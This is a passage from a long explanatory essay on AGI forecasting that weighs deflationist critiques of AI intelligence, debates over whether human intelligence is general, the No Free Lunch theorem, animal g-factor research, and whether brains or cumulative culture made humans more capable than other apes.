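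The gap closed fastest in few-shot learning, or learning a task from only a few examples. Shevlin and colleagues called sorting new images into categories this way "a daunting challenge". Within a year, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up many language tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no change to its connection strengths. GPT-3 had already learned from far more text than any person could read, so this success did not make it an efficient learner overall.

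The 2019 article also claimed that systems did well on tests of general intelligence, such as the Turing test and machine translation, by techniques that would not work on other problems. This is not true of LLMs, which pass such tests with the same network they use for everything else.

Transfer is harder to judge. In 2021 Mitchell told the mathematician Steven Strogatz about a program that had mastered an Atari video game but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. When Strogatz asked in July 2026 whether machines still had this weakness, she replied that LLMs are "trained on everything", so in a sense they don't have to transfer anything. She did not know how to apply the idea of transfer to such a system, especially in mathematics, where so much of human knowledge is written down. By then an AI had solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of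 points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, by connecting two parts of mathematics in a way that had hardly been tried. Mitchell called that creative. The 2019 verdict on transfer therefore no longer holds within mathematics. Outside mathematics the question is open, partly because researchers who don't know what a model was trained on can't tell which tasks are new to it.

LLMs have a mixed record of correcting errors. Those that reason at length often detect a mistake and try another approach, and a proof checker can identify exactly which step failed. But Mitchell and her collaborators have found that a model can write a coherent short story and then fail in strange ways when someone asks questions about it, which a system with a firm grasp of what it wrote should not do.

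Machines are still worse than animals at retaining what they learn. In 2019, a neural network that learned a new task, even one very similar to the last, could forget how to do the earlier one. Researchers had found that locking the most important connections reduced this "catastrophic forgetting." LLM developers mostly avoid the problem by training a model on many subjects together, which gives it a wide range of skills but doesn't let it keep learning afterward. A model in use usually has fixed connection strengths, so it holds new information only in the current conversation or in notes its software saves, whereas a crow that discovers where a neighbor puts out food remembers the place without such aids.

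Despite these gaps, Shevlin and colleagues saw "no reason that AGI is in principle impossible", since nature already contains complex systems with general intelligence. They also left open whether AI needed radically new ideas. The philosopher David Hume thought that all mental operations consist in associating ideas, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike explained animal behavior in a similar way. If they were roughly right, existing methods of learning from reward might lead most of the way to general intelligence, and it might be that "using bigger networks with more compute is all we need". Shevlin and colleagues expected that the next decade would probably be crucial in settling the matter. Seven years later, few-shot learning and breadth have arrived, largely through bigger networks and more computation. This is evidence in favor of scale, although scale has not yet solved retention.

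### What the Santa Fe group agreed on

As machines closed some of these gaps, deflationists focused more on how AI companies define and measure intelligence. From March 31 to April 2, 2026, Mitchell and John Krakauer, a neurologist and neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, brought together researchers in neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and AI. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), the group examined whether the companies' definitions of AGI are coherent and how much they overlap with cognitive scientists' ideas of intelligence.

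Mitchell complained that the companies treat intelligence as if it could be broken down into small tasks, and that high scores on those tasks often don't carry over to the real world. Krakauer said that art and science are especially hard to reduce to tasks because curiosity drives them and they have no fixed end. He objected to the companies' suggestion that AI will match the human innovation that produced antibiotics, the Moon landings and *Middlemarch*.

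The agreement Mitchell described to the Santa Fe Institute was modest. Members accepted that much talk about AGI relies on an idea of intelligence that need not be the main concern of researchers who study human and animal minds. Someone could accept this and still expect a machine to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI next year. Members disagreed on other points, which neither Mitchell nor the institute identified. The group planned to synthesize its thinking in a position paper.

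Deflationists differ over how much to reject. During the meeting, Mitchell hosted a talk at the institute by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In the abstract, *Getting the G out of AGI* (Santa Fe Institute, 2026), Vallor urges scientists to help discredit the concept of general intelligence, as they once discarded phlogiston, the substance chemists thought burning things released. Mitchell's essay is milder because it allows for general abilities alongside specialized ones. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Bender rejects even the broader term "artificial intelligence", which in her view has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She also considers it an unfounded assumption that learning and intelligence are computable.

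These criticisms of vocabulary do little to weaken a forecast. Chemists gave up phlogiston because oxygen explained combustion better, whereas Vallor would replace the question of when AGI will arrive with a different question, about which capabilities people and the planet need. That may be a better question for governments, but answering it would not show what machines will be able to do in 2030. Bender is right that the founders of AI offered a conjecture and not a proof, but a misleading name for a group of technologies doesn't limit what any one of them can do.

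Vallor also coined or popularized the phrase "the tyranny of tasks", which Mitchell used in the Quanta Magazine interview for the habit of describing AI entirely by the separate tasks it can do. This habit leads people to assume that a system able to do the tasks in a job can do the job. Mitchell's example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said nobody should train as a radiologist anymore, because AI would take over the work within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI systems beat doctors on tests of reading scans. The example shows that success on a benchmark can come long before a machine replaces anyone, but it leaves unclear how much of the remaining work AI could not do, since laws, habits and rising demand for scans can also keep people employed.

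### The charge of "Justaism"

Some critics dismiss LLMs much more quickly, saying that an LLM is "just a next-token predictor" and therefore cannot think. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) answer this argument in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They call it "Justaism", after the word "just", and trace the label to Aaronson, the computer scientist who described the autumn proofs. They object that the critics seldom name the ability that LLMs supposedly lack.

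Their main counterexample is human evolution. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". But selection for that simple result produced people who do mathematics and write novels, so a simple training objective doesn't guarantee a simple system.

Hussain and colleagues concede that the comparison is imperfect. Our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than a collection of online text, and competition for resources may have pushed evolution toward intelligence in a way that text prediction does not. But they describe another way training could give a model something like human goals. People wrote most of the training text for their own purposes, and a model that represents those purposes can predict the text better. They also point out that developers now train LLMs by reward as well, so "just a next-token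 predictor" is an inaccurate description.

A second kind of Justaism holds that an LLM cannot think because it is a machine. If thinking is human by definition, the claim is true but uninformative. Biologists once reserved emotion and self-awareness for people, and learned a good deal when they stopped doing so. A more cautious version only requires very strong evidence that a machine thinks, because people readily see minds in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues share this concern, but note that people also tend to make the opposite error of considering themselves unique. They ask researchers to hold people and machines to the same standard and to settle disputes with tests.

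Hussain and colleagues' rebuttal succeeds against the slogan but leaves most of the deflationary case untouched, as they intended. They explicitly exempt critics who document particular failures in LLMs and critics who argue from a theory, such as Bender's earlier distinction between the form of language and its meaning. Shevlin and colleagues named three abilities that researchers could measure, and Mitchell names world models, so neither argument is Justaism. Hussain and colleagues ask critics to make a specific, testable claim about what is missing, and they do not argue that LLMs think.

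*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) attempts to supply such claims systematically. It draws on psychology and neuroscience to list abilities that seem important to general intelligence, so that researchers can test machines on each. It also allows that some features of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack. A deflationist who forecasts a late date for AGI therefore has to show that machines need the ability they lack.

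### How deflationists read the autumn proofs

The hardest test in this debate came from mathematics in the autumn of 2026. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, is ironic. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for LLMs from a 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote, and it implies that they string words together at random from patterns they have seen. The irony counts against anyone who used the phrase to predict that LLMs could never do original mathematics, but by then most deflationists accepted that the results were impressive and disputed what followed from them.

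The psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. His first reason is that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided Claude for months. Marcus argues that AGI would not have needed a person to do this. This is a good argument under a definition such as OpenAI's, which requires a high degree of autonomy. It is weaker if the standard is individual people, who also do much of their best work with collaborators. Shevlin and colleagues suggested in 2019 that people working with machines might form part of the first "artificial" general intelligence, and Alpöge's work with Claude resembles what they described.

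The astrophysicist Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people chose the problems behind OpenAI's results in October and gave the machines the history of earlier work on them. He still considers the results an achievement "full stop". Human mathematicians also inherit their problems and methods, so dependence on earlier work doesn't distinguish machines from people. The ability to choose which problems deserve attention may distinguish them, but none of the proofs tested it.

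Marcus also complained that the Riemann proof was inelegant, at 250,000 pages, and had yet to yield any new technique. Alpöge had given that page count as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later put the true length at about 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The proof was still extremely hard for people to follow, which matters to mathematicians who want to learn from it. But the Unique Games proof contains a new construction, so a lack of new ideas can't be a general weakness of AI mathematics.

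In July, before the largest results, Mitchell asked whether a machine takeover of pure mathematics would spread to other fields or, like Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, would not. She added that solving every Erdős problem would not give the average person reason to fear for their job. In November, Marcus said the Riemann proof felt to him like Deep Blue, a feat of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. The comparison is a fair warning against reading too much into one famous success, but it fits the machines badly because Claude, unlike Deep Blue, is not limited to one task.

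Marcus's argument about resources is more useful for forecasting. Claude used the proof checker Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that a large community wrote in Lean over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing equivalent, so Marcus expects methods that rely on checking to help much less in those fields.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so AI had not simply solved a famous problem that happened to suit it. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

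Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that checking made the result possible. They disagree about how much valuable work people can make checkable, and about what happens if that work includes AI research. A company can measure within days or weeks whether a new training method lowers a model's loss. If AI improves its own training enough, it might also become better at work that is hard to check. Neither Marcus's point about Lean and mathlib nor Yudkowsky's prediction settles whether this will happen.

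Evidence from ordinary work would help settle the matter, but there is little so far. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026) listed the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Attempts to measure this gap include simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organizes live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

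## Whether human intelligence is general at all

People who ask whether a machine's skill at mathematics will carry over to running a café usually take human beings as their standard of generality. Yann LeCun thinks this is a mistake, because people are specialists who don't notice their own limits. He argued about it publicly with Demis Hassabis in December 2025. Two months later he set out his side in the paper he wrote with Goldfeder and two others, which proposes dropping the term AGI.

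### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense. He said people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized. His main example was chess. A computer chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible moves and replies, but people have too little memory to search broadly and are too slow to search deeply. "We suck at it," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Fast Company (2025) reports that he also mentioned tasks at which many animals do better than people.

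He argued that people nevertheless feel that their intelligence is general because they never consider the many problems they can't imagine.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence." He conceded that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kind of problem it learns from, but he thinks generality concerns what a system could learn in principle. He said that human brains and today's large AI models approximate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Systems built this way, he said, can learn anything computable if they have enough time, memory and data.

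He was more interested in the fact that people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, than in how well they play the game. He also found it incredible that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, can play so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

The appeal to Turing machines is not enough to support Hassabis's conclusion. A laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, but few people would call it a general intelligence, because it can't work out which program a new problem requires. A person with a pencil and enough paper could follow a chess program's instructions exactly, but too slowly for the ability to be useful. If the program examined a million positions a second and the person needed ten seconds for each, repeating one second of its work would take almost four months without a break.

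His point about invention is stronger. Nothing in the life of hunter-gatherers resembled calculus or a Boeing 747, so human abilities reach well beyond the tasks that evolution selected them for. However, thousands of people built the 747 using knowledge inherited from earlier generations, so it is better evidence of what people can do together than of what one brain can do.

### The case that people are specialists

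Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two things people may mean when they call human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around, handling objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialize in any task they choose, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both ideas are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the model of it.

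They answer the claim about ordinary adults by asking one to play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. They answer the claim about specializing with Carlsen, who represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, yet it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, people adapt extremely well to the kinds of task that mattered for survival and badly to many others. Bats, for example, echolocate far better than any person can.

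Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and say that people have neither. Following Legg and Hutter, they define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They take Hassabis's general intelligence to be the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

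In an earlier interview, LeCun gave a rough calculation to support this. About a million nerve fibers leave each eye. Suppose that each fiber is either on or off, and that a visual task means answering yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. There are then 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. No brain could be wired to perform more than a tiny fraction of them.

LeCun's calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that people lack any useful ability. Almost all of the tasks it counts assign yes or no to patterns at random. Tasks people care about, such as recognizing a dog or reading a word, belong to the tiny fraction that follow some rule. To show that human vision is narrow in a way that matters, LeCun would need to show that it can't handle many of these.

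The chess example has a different weakness because it concerns how good people are, which Agüera y Arcas separates from how general they are. Someone who can cook, argue a case in court, repair a roof and play a fair game of chess has broad abilities even if a machine beats her at each. The example does show that the best human performance is not an upper limit, so a machine that reaches it may keep improving.

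LeCun's claim about unimaginable problems is difficult to test, since nobody can give an example of one. People have discovered and studied the limits that he and his co-authors do describe, and have even built chess programs and sonar to get around them. People can evidently conceive of at least some abilities they lack.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem. The computer scientist David Wolpert published versions of it for learning and for search in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal to explain the learning version. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and a learner must predict from these features whether it will taste good.

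Three yes-or-no facts make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind may be tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions, or complete ways of labeling the eight kinds. After the learner tastes seven kinds, only two functions still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. Either prediction is therefore right under one function and wrong under the other. This is true whatever the first seven bowls tasted like, so every learner averages 50% on the last bowl across all 256 functions.

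A learner that has tasted fewer bowls does no better. After six bowls, four functions remain possible. The learner gets both remaining bowls right under one function, one bowl right under two functions, and neither right under the last, so it again averages 50%. A perverse learner that tastes seven good bowls and concludes that the eighth must be bad does as well as a sensible one.

The result depends on giving every function equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that this amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, because a guess about the next bowl is no better than a coin toss however many bowls the learner has tried. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), which Hutter co-wrote, gives a similar example. If every sequence of sky colors were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

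In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) replies that he never meant to recommend giving equal weight to all possible problems. He uses equal weights to compare algorithms, and concludes that nobody can justify preferring one algorithm without assuming something about which problems will arise. His example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between algorithms by testing each on data held back from training. Without such an assumption, there is no formal reason to prefer the algorithm that does best on the test to the one that does worst. He adds that saying the real world is not random isn't enough, because that alone doesn't establish which algorithm suits it.

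Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on weights. For every algorithm that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is enough to support Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that no system can be competent at literally everything, and Hassabis had already granted that finite systems specialize. But it doesn't follow that people or machines are narrow in the actual world, since the situations in which they would fail may never arise.

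How far one learner can go therefore depends on how much real problems have in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they share a great deal, because real data tend to follow simple patterns. They measure simplicity by how far a computer can compress the data. Among all strings of ones and zeros of a given length, at most about two in a million can be shortened by 20 digits or more, but real datasets compress easily. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links as images, then gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned from the tables even though they had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. GPT-3 also favored number sequences that came from short rules, and language models with random, untrained connection strengths had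 a similar preference.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single kind of network can learn in many fields because its preference for simple patterns fits the world. Wolpert could rightly object that mathematics cannot prove this assumption, but a forecaster only needs it to be true of this world. A better objection is that the experiments don't cover problems nobody has thought of, because people collected all these datasets expecting to find something in them. This helps LeCun's claim about human blind spots but hardly affects a forecast about machines doing human work.

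Goldfeder and colleagues also make the more practical argument that a system with finite energy and computation can do better at one task if it uses none of them on unrelated tasks. They also cite "negative transfer," in which training on one task makes a network worse at another. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded through training and design aimed at that one problem. They therefore think that different AI systems should handle protein folding and household tasks such as folding laundry.

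The argument is plausible for proteins and laundry, but its strength depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Claude helped Alpöge find his computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and is not a specialized mathematics program, so it is a counterexample to any strong version of their claim. They might answer that a broad model can contain specialized parts, and they mention models that send each query through a different subset of their connections. But an employer who can give one system many kinds of work has little reason to care whether it has specialized parts.

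### The g factor in people and other animals

Psychologists have a different reason for thinking that human intelligence is general. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, Charles Spearman first noticed that children who got good grades in one school subject tended to get good grades in others, and thought that a single general ability, now called the g factor, produced this pattern. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures.

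Yet g can't show how broad human intelligence is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g describes differences within a population and does not measure how general any member is. If some of a hundred pocket calculators had weak batteries, those calculators would add, multiply and take square roots more slowly. A single factor would explain almost all the differences in the hundred calculators' scores, but every calculator would be equally narrow. Conversely, a hundred people with identical, very broad abilities would have no g factor, because their scores wouldn't differ.

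Studies of animals might show whether g reflects more than a statistical pattern. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed these studies in *The evolution of general intelligence* and found the results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They cautioned that researchers still had to confirm that g represented general intelligence in these animals, particularly in primates, and proposed tests for this.

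Mice are the best-studied animals. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments in which Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five tasks that called for different kinds of learning. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and one factor explained 38% to 43% of the variation. As in people, those with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, also tended to score higher. Most of the bird species studied so far show a similar pattern. But in song sparrows, researchers found two factors, and some tasks were unrelated to the main one, perhaps because the birds' performance was inconsistent from year to year.

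*General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that the general factor explains 30% to 60% of the variation across animal studies, a range that includes the usual human figures. It also found that in one wild bird species, females with higher general scores raised fewer fledglings. If that held widely, evolution would not always favor general ability, even where it exists.

The percentages may mean less than they seem to, because changing the tasks in a set can change the size of the factor. A factor can also appear without any general ability if all the tasks rely on one particular skill, such as associating a cue with food. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* adds that animals may solve most of the tasks by association while people look for rules, in which case similar statistics in mice and humans would have different causes.

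Several commentators on the review by Burkart and colleagues rejected its inference from statistics to how minds work. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" and see no basis for conclusions about how minds evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in the title of their comment, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also object to ranking species by cognitive ability. In their response, *Future directions for studying the evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart and colleagues described the comments as partly incompatible with one another and tried to turn the disagreements into testable predictions.

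The psychologist Juliane Bräuer and colleagues make the opposing case most directly in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition: There Is Not "One Cognition"* (2020). They argue that researchers overrate the skills that people are good at and assume that these skills go together in other animals because they do in humans. But many species are outstanding in one area and poor in others. Following a pointing gesture, using tools, taking another's perspective and cooperating can each evolve separately, in response to the demands of a species' physical and social environment.

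These two bodies of evidence are more compatible than they seem. Matzel compared mice with other mice, while Bräuer and colleagues discuss differences between species. Mice that learn quickly in one task could learn quickly in most others, even though mice as a species are good at some things and bad at others. People could likewise have an ability that helps with nearly everything they attempt and still have the strengths and weaknesses of a particular kind of ape. Bräuer and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that intelligence forms a single scale with humans at the top, but they don't show that each human skill is separate from the rest.

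### What this changes about timelines

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that AI, like people, can be very useful without being general. A company could use one system to keep accounts, another to write contracts and a third to answer customers, and lay off most of an office without owning anything that LeCun would call general. The claim that people are specialists is therefore not, on its own, a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

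LeCun's doubts about timing have a different basis. Brown University (2026) reports that he considers LLMs essentially a dead end because he thinks human-level intelligence needs a world model that predicts the results of actions. In his view, developers will have to train such models on video, audio and other noisy data as well as text.

Hassabis shares some of these doubts, although he considers the brain extremely general. At Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026), and both he and LeCun said that today's LLMs are not a path to it. Later that year, Hassabis said at Google's I/O conference that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder, a forecast that depends on how quickly he expects researchers to supply what current systems lack.

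Specialization affects a forecast if it means that progress in one field brings little progress in others. Suppose someone divides human work into ten fields and gives machines an 80% chance of matching people in each by 2035. If one general ability drives progress in all ten, machines will probably succeed or fail everywhere together, so the chance that they match people in all ten is also about 80%. If each field needs its own advance, that chance falls to 0.8^10, about 11%. But the chance of success in at least six of the ten rises from about 80% to about 97%, because failure in some fields no longer makes failure in the others more likely.

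The same belief about specialization can therefore make AGI look much later if the definition requires nearly everything people can do, and slightly sooner if it requires most paid work. Real fields of work probably fall between these extremes, since they share some skills, such as reading and planning, but not others.

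## Whether brains or culture made humans more capable than other apes

It is unclear whether the Boeing 747 should be credited to the human brain or to inherited knowledge, and the same doubt applies to everything that sets people apart from other apes. Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, yet they have no mathematics, medicine or aircraft. Some researchers attribute the difference to the individual human brain, and others to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until nobody could invent them alone. The answer matters for AGI because a company can build a very capable network in a few years, but people took thousands of generations to build their culture.

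### The case for the brain

The human brain is roughly three times as large as the brains of other great apes. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) puts it at about 2% of body mass and about 20% of energy use at rest. Natural selection would be unlikely to have kept an organ that uses so much energy unless it brought a large benefit. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, roughly twice as many as in a chimpanzee's cortex. In the simplest version of the brain explanation, the extra neurons gave people better memory, faster learning and longer-range planning, which helped with everything they did.

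Some people expect AGI to come from scale, and the view that humans became more capable mainly because evolution enlarged a brain of the same basic design suits them. If that view is right, enlarging an artificial network might have a similar effect. But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, since the long-finned pilot whale has an estimated 37 billion in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person has. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett add that brains did not grow evenly. A macaque's primary visual cortex is about half the size of a human's, but the areas that process vision further are only 14% of the human size. They argue that brains evolved together with particular senses and bodies, so counting neurons leaves out much of what changed.

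Other researchers think people acquired a new way of thinking, not just more of the old one. In *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, the psychologists Hummel and Heaton (2025) explore the hypothesis that the human brain is a symbol system, one that can combine a limited set of elements into an enormous number of expressions and reason with them. A cat about to jump needs to know that a particular surface will hold it, which is a fact about one thing, whereas someone packing a suitcase has to judge whether one object fits inside another, which is a relation between two objects that could be anything.

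To represent the fact that a lion is larger than a monkey, a brain has to attach the role "larger" to the lion and "smaller" to the monkey, and be able to swap the roles without changing what any of the four elements means. One theory is that neurons make these attachments by firing in step with their current partners. Researchers have observed such synchrony in monkeys, cats and even insects, so Hummel and Heaton think people must also be able to join several attachments into a single relation and to match one system of relations to another, as a student does when she works out which parts of a physics problem correspond to force, mass and acceleration. Relations can then contain other relations, as in the thought that Mary knows a nucleus is larger than an electron, and the number of possible thoughts becomes unlimited.

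Hummel and Heaton ran 17 computer simulations to compare systems that had these abilities with systems that lacked them. They designed the tasks so that no feature of an object gave away the answer. The results fitted their hypothesis. Hummel and Heaton suggest that symbolic thought required two separate mutations in the same organism. That might explain why it came so late, having existed for at most about one million years of the two-billion-year history of multicellular life.

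The simulations show what one kind of network needs for certain tasks, but not how our ancestors came to do them. A genetic change also can't explain why people with essentially modern brains lived by foraging for most of their history and then built cities within a few thousand years. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 consist largely of relations nested inside other relations. Networks can evidently produce and use such structures without being designed as symbol systems, so this part of the difference between humans and other apes looks less like an obstacle to AGI than it once did.

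Language is part of both explanations, because people need a suitable brain to learn it and then use it to pass on what they know. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute human achievement to "communities of knowledge" that language, especially written language, made possible. They find that many animals also have the other ingredients they consider essential, such as invention and complex inference. In their view, apart from complex language, human intelligence does not differ in kind from that of other animals.

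### The case for culture

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet. People copy a technique accurately enough that it doesn't slip back, somebody improves it, and the next generation starts from the improved version.

Anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* illustrates how little a brain can do without inherited cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived partly on cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers gathered nardoo, but they didn't know all the steps that make it safe, and they weakened and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had ordinary human brains and a strong motive to solve the problem, but they lacked a recipe that local people had worked out long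 before.

The story shows that a human brain is not sufficient, but the brain still matters, since chimpanzees raised in human homes like children never acquired human language or technology. Supporters of the cultural explanation accept this, but they disagree about what the brain contributes. Tomasello thinks children inherit special social abilities, such as sharing attention and goals with others. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people learn many of these abilities from one another. She compares them to reading, which is far too recent to have evolved genetically, yet readers develop specialized brain circuits for it through practice. If Heyes is right, a fairly general learner can acquire from its surroundings much of what seems distinctively human, which is encouraging for machine learning.

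Michael Muthukrishna, who has worked with Henrich, treats a society as a "collective brain" whose inventiveness depends on how many people it connects, how accurately they learn and how much they differ. He and his colleagues have also simulated brains and culture evolving together. In their simulations, a large brain is worth having when there is a lot to learn from others, and large-brained learners can sustain more culture. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and the useful question is how people and apes differ before culture has had much time to affect them.

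### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children too young to have learned much from school, writing or mathematics. They reasoned that if people have more general intelligence, the children should do better on everything. If people have special abilities for learning from others, the children should do better on social tasks but only as well as the apes on physical ones.

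The 16 tasks took each participant three to five hours in all. The physical tasks included following a reward as its hiding place moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves, followed a person's gaze or worked out what someone had tried and failed to do.

| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
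|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | About 68% | About 68% | About 59% |
| Social tasks | About 74% | 33% to 36% | 33% to 36% |

Children and chimpanzees had equal averages but differed on some tasks. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick, and children were better at causal problems that they had to think through before touching anything. The social results were more uniform, with children ahead of both apes in social learning, communication and understanding other minds.

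The pattern counts against the idea that humans are ahead of apes by the same margin in everything from early childhood, but it is weaker evidence about why. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected in 2008 that a human experimenter tested every participant, so only the children dealt with a member of their own species. This would lower the apes' scores most on the social tasks. The children had also been using language for about a year, so the tests can't separate social ability from the effects of language. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. A human advantage in physical reasoning could appear later because the brain matures, because people learn such reasoning from their culture, or both.

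Seed and Tomasello (2010) argue that all primates perceive much the same world of objects in space, and that the skills found only in humans probably evolved quite recently, along with a cultural way of life.

### Copying without understanding

Apes learn from one another, but they seem to lack the human readiness to copy a procedure exactly. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, including some actions that did nothing. The chimpanzees copied every action when the box was opaque. When it was transparent and they could see which actions were useless, they skipped those and took the reward. The children copied the useless actions with both boxes.

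The chimpanzees were more efficient, but the children's habit is better for preserving a technique that nobody fully understands. For example, a cook who skips a seemingly pointless step in preparing nardoo may poison the family.

In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested cultural accumulation with a puzzle box that had three stages, each of which built on the last and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members reached it within two and a half hours. Children taught and copied one another and gave rewards away, and those who received more of this help got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this. The experiment supports the view that culture accumulates through several social habits together, although it can't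 show whether children inherit those habits or learn them.

### Group size and the dispute over Tasmania

If knowledge accumulates in groups, larger and better-connected groups should have more complex technology. In 2004, Henrich proposed a mathematical version of this idea to explain an apparent loss of technology in Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there with a toolkit of some two dozen items, much simpler than the mainland's. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate a good deal of fish, but later ones did neither.

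In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most fall short, but a few happen to do better than their teacher. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by:

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

- α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, so it is larger for skills that are hard to learn.
- β is how widely learners' results vary.
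- N is the number of learners, and ln N is its natural logarithm. In a larger group, the luckiest learner tends to be luckier.

Skill improves if the result is positive and decays if it is negative. The break-even population is e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, this is about 1,700 people, so 4,000 Tasmanians would keep improving the skill. If α is nine times β, the break-even population is about 4,500, and they would slowly lose it. A small group can therefore keep simple techniques but lose difficult ones without anyone becoming less intelligent.

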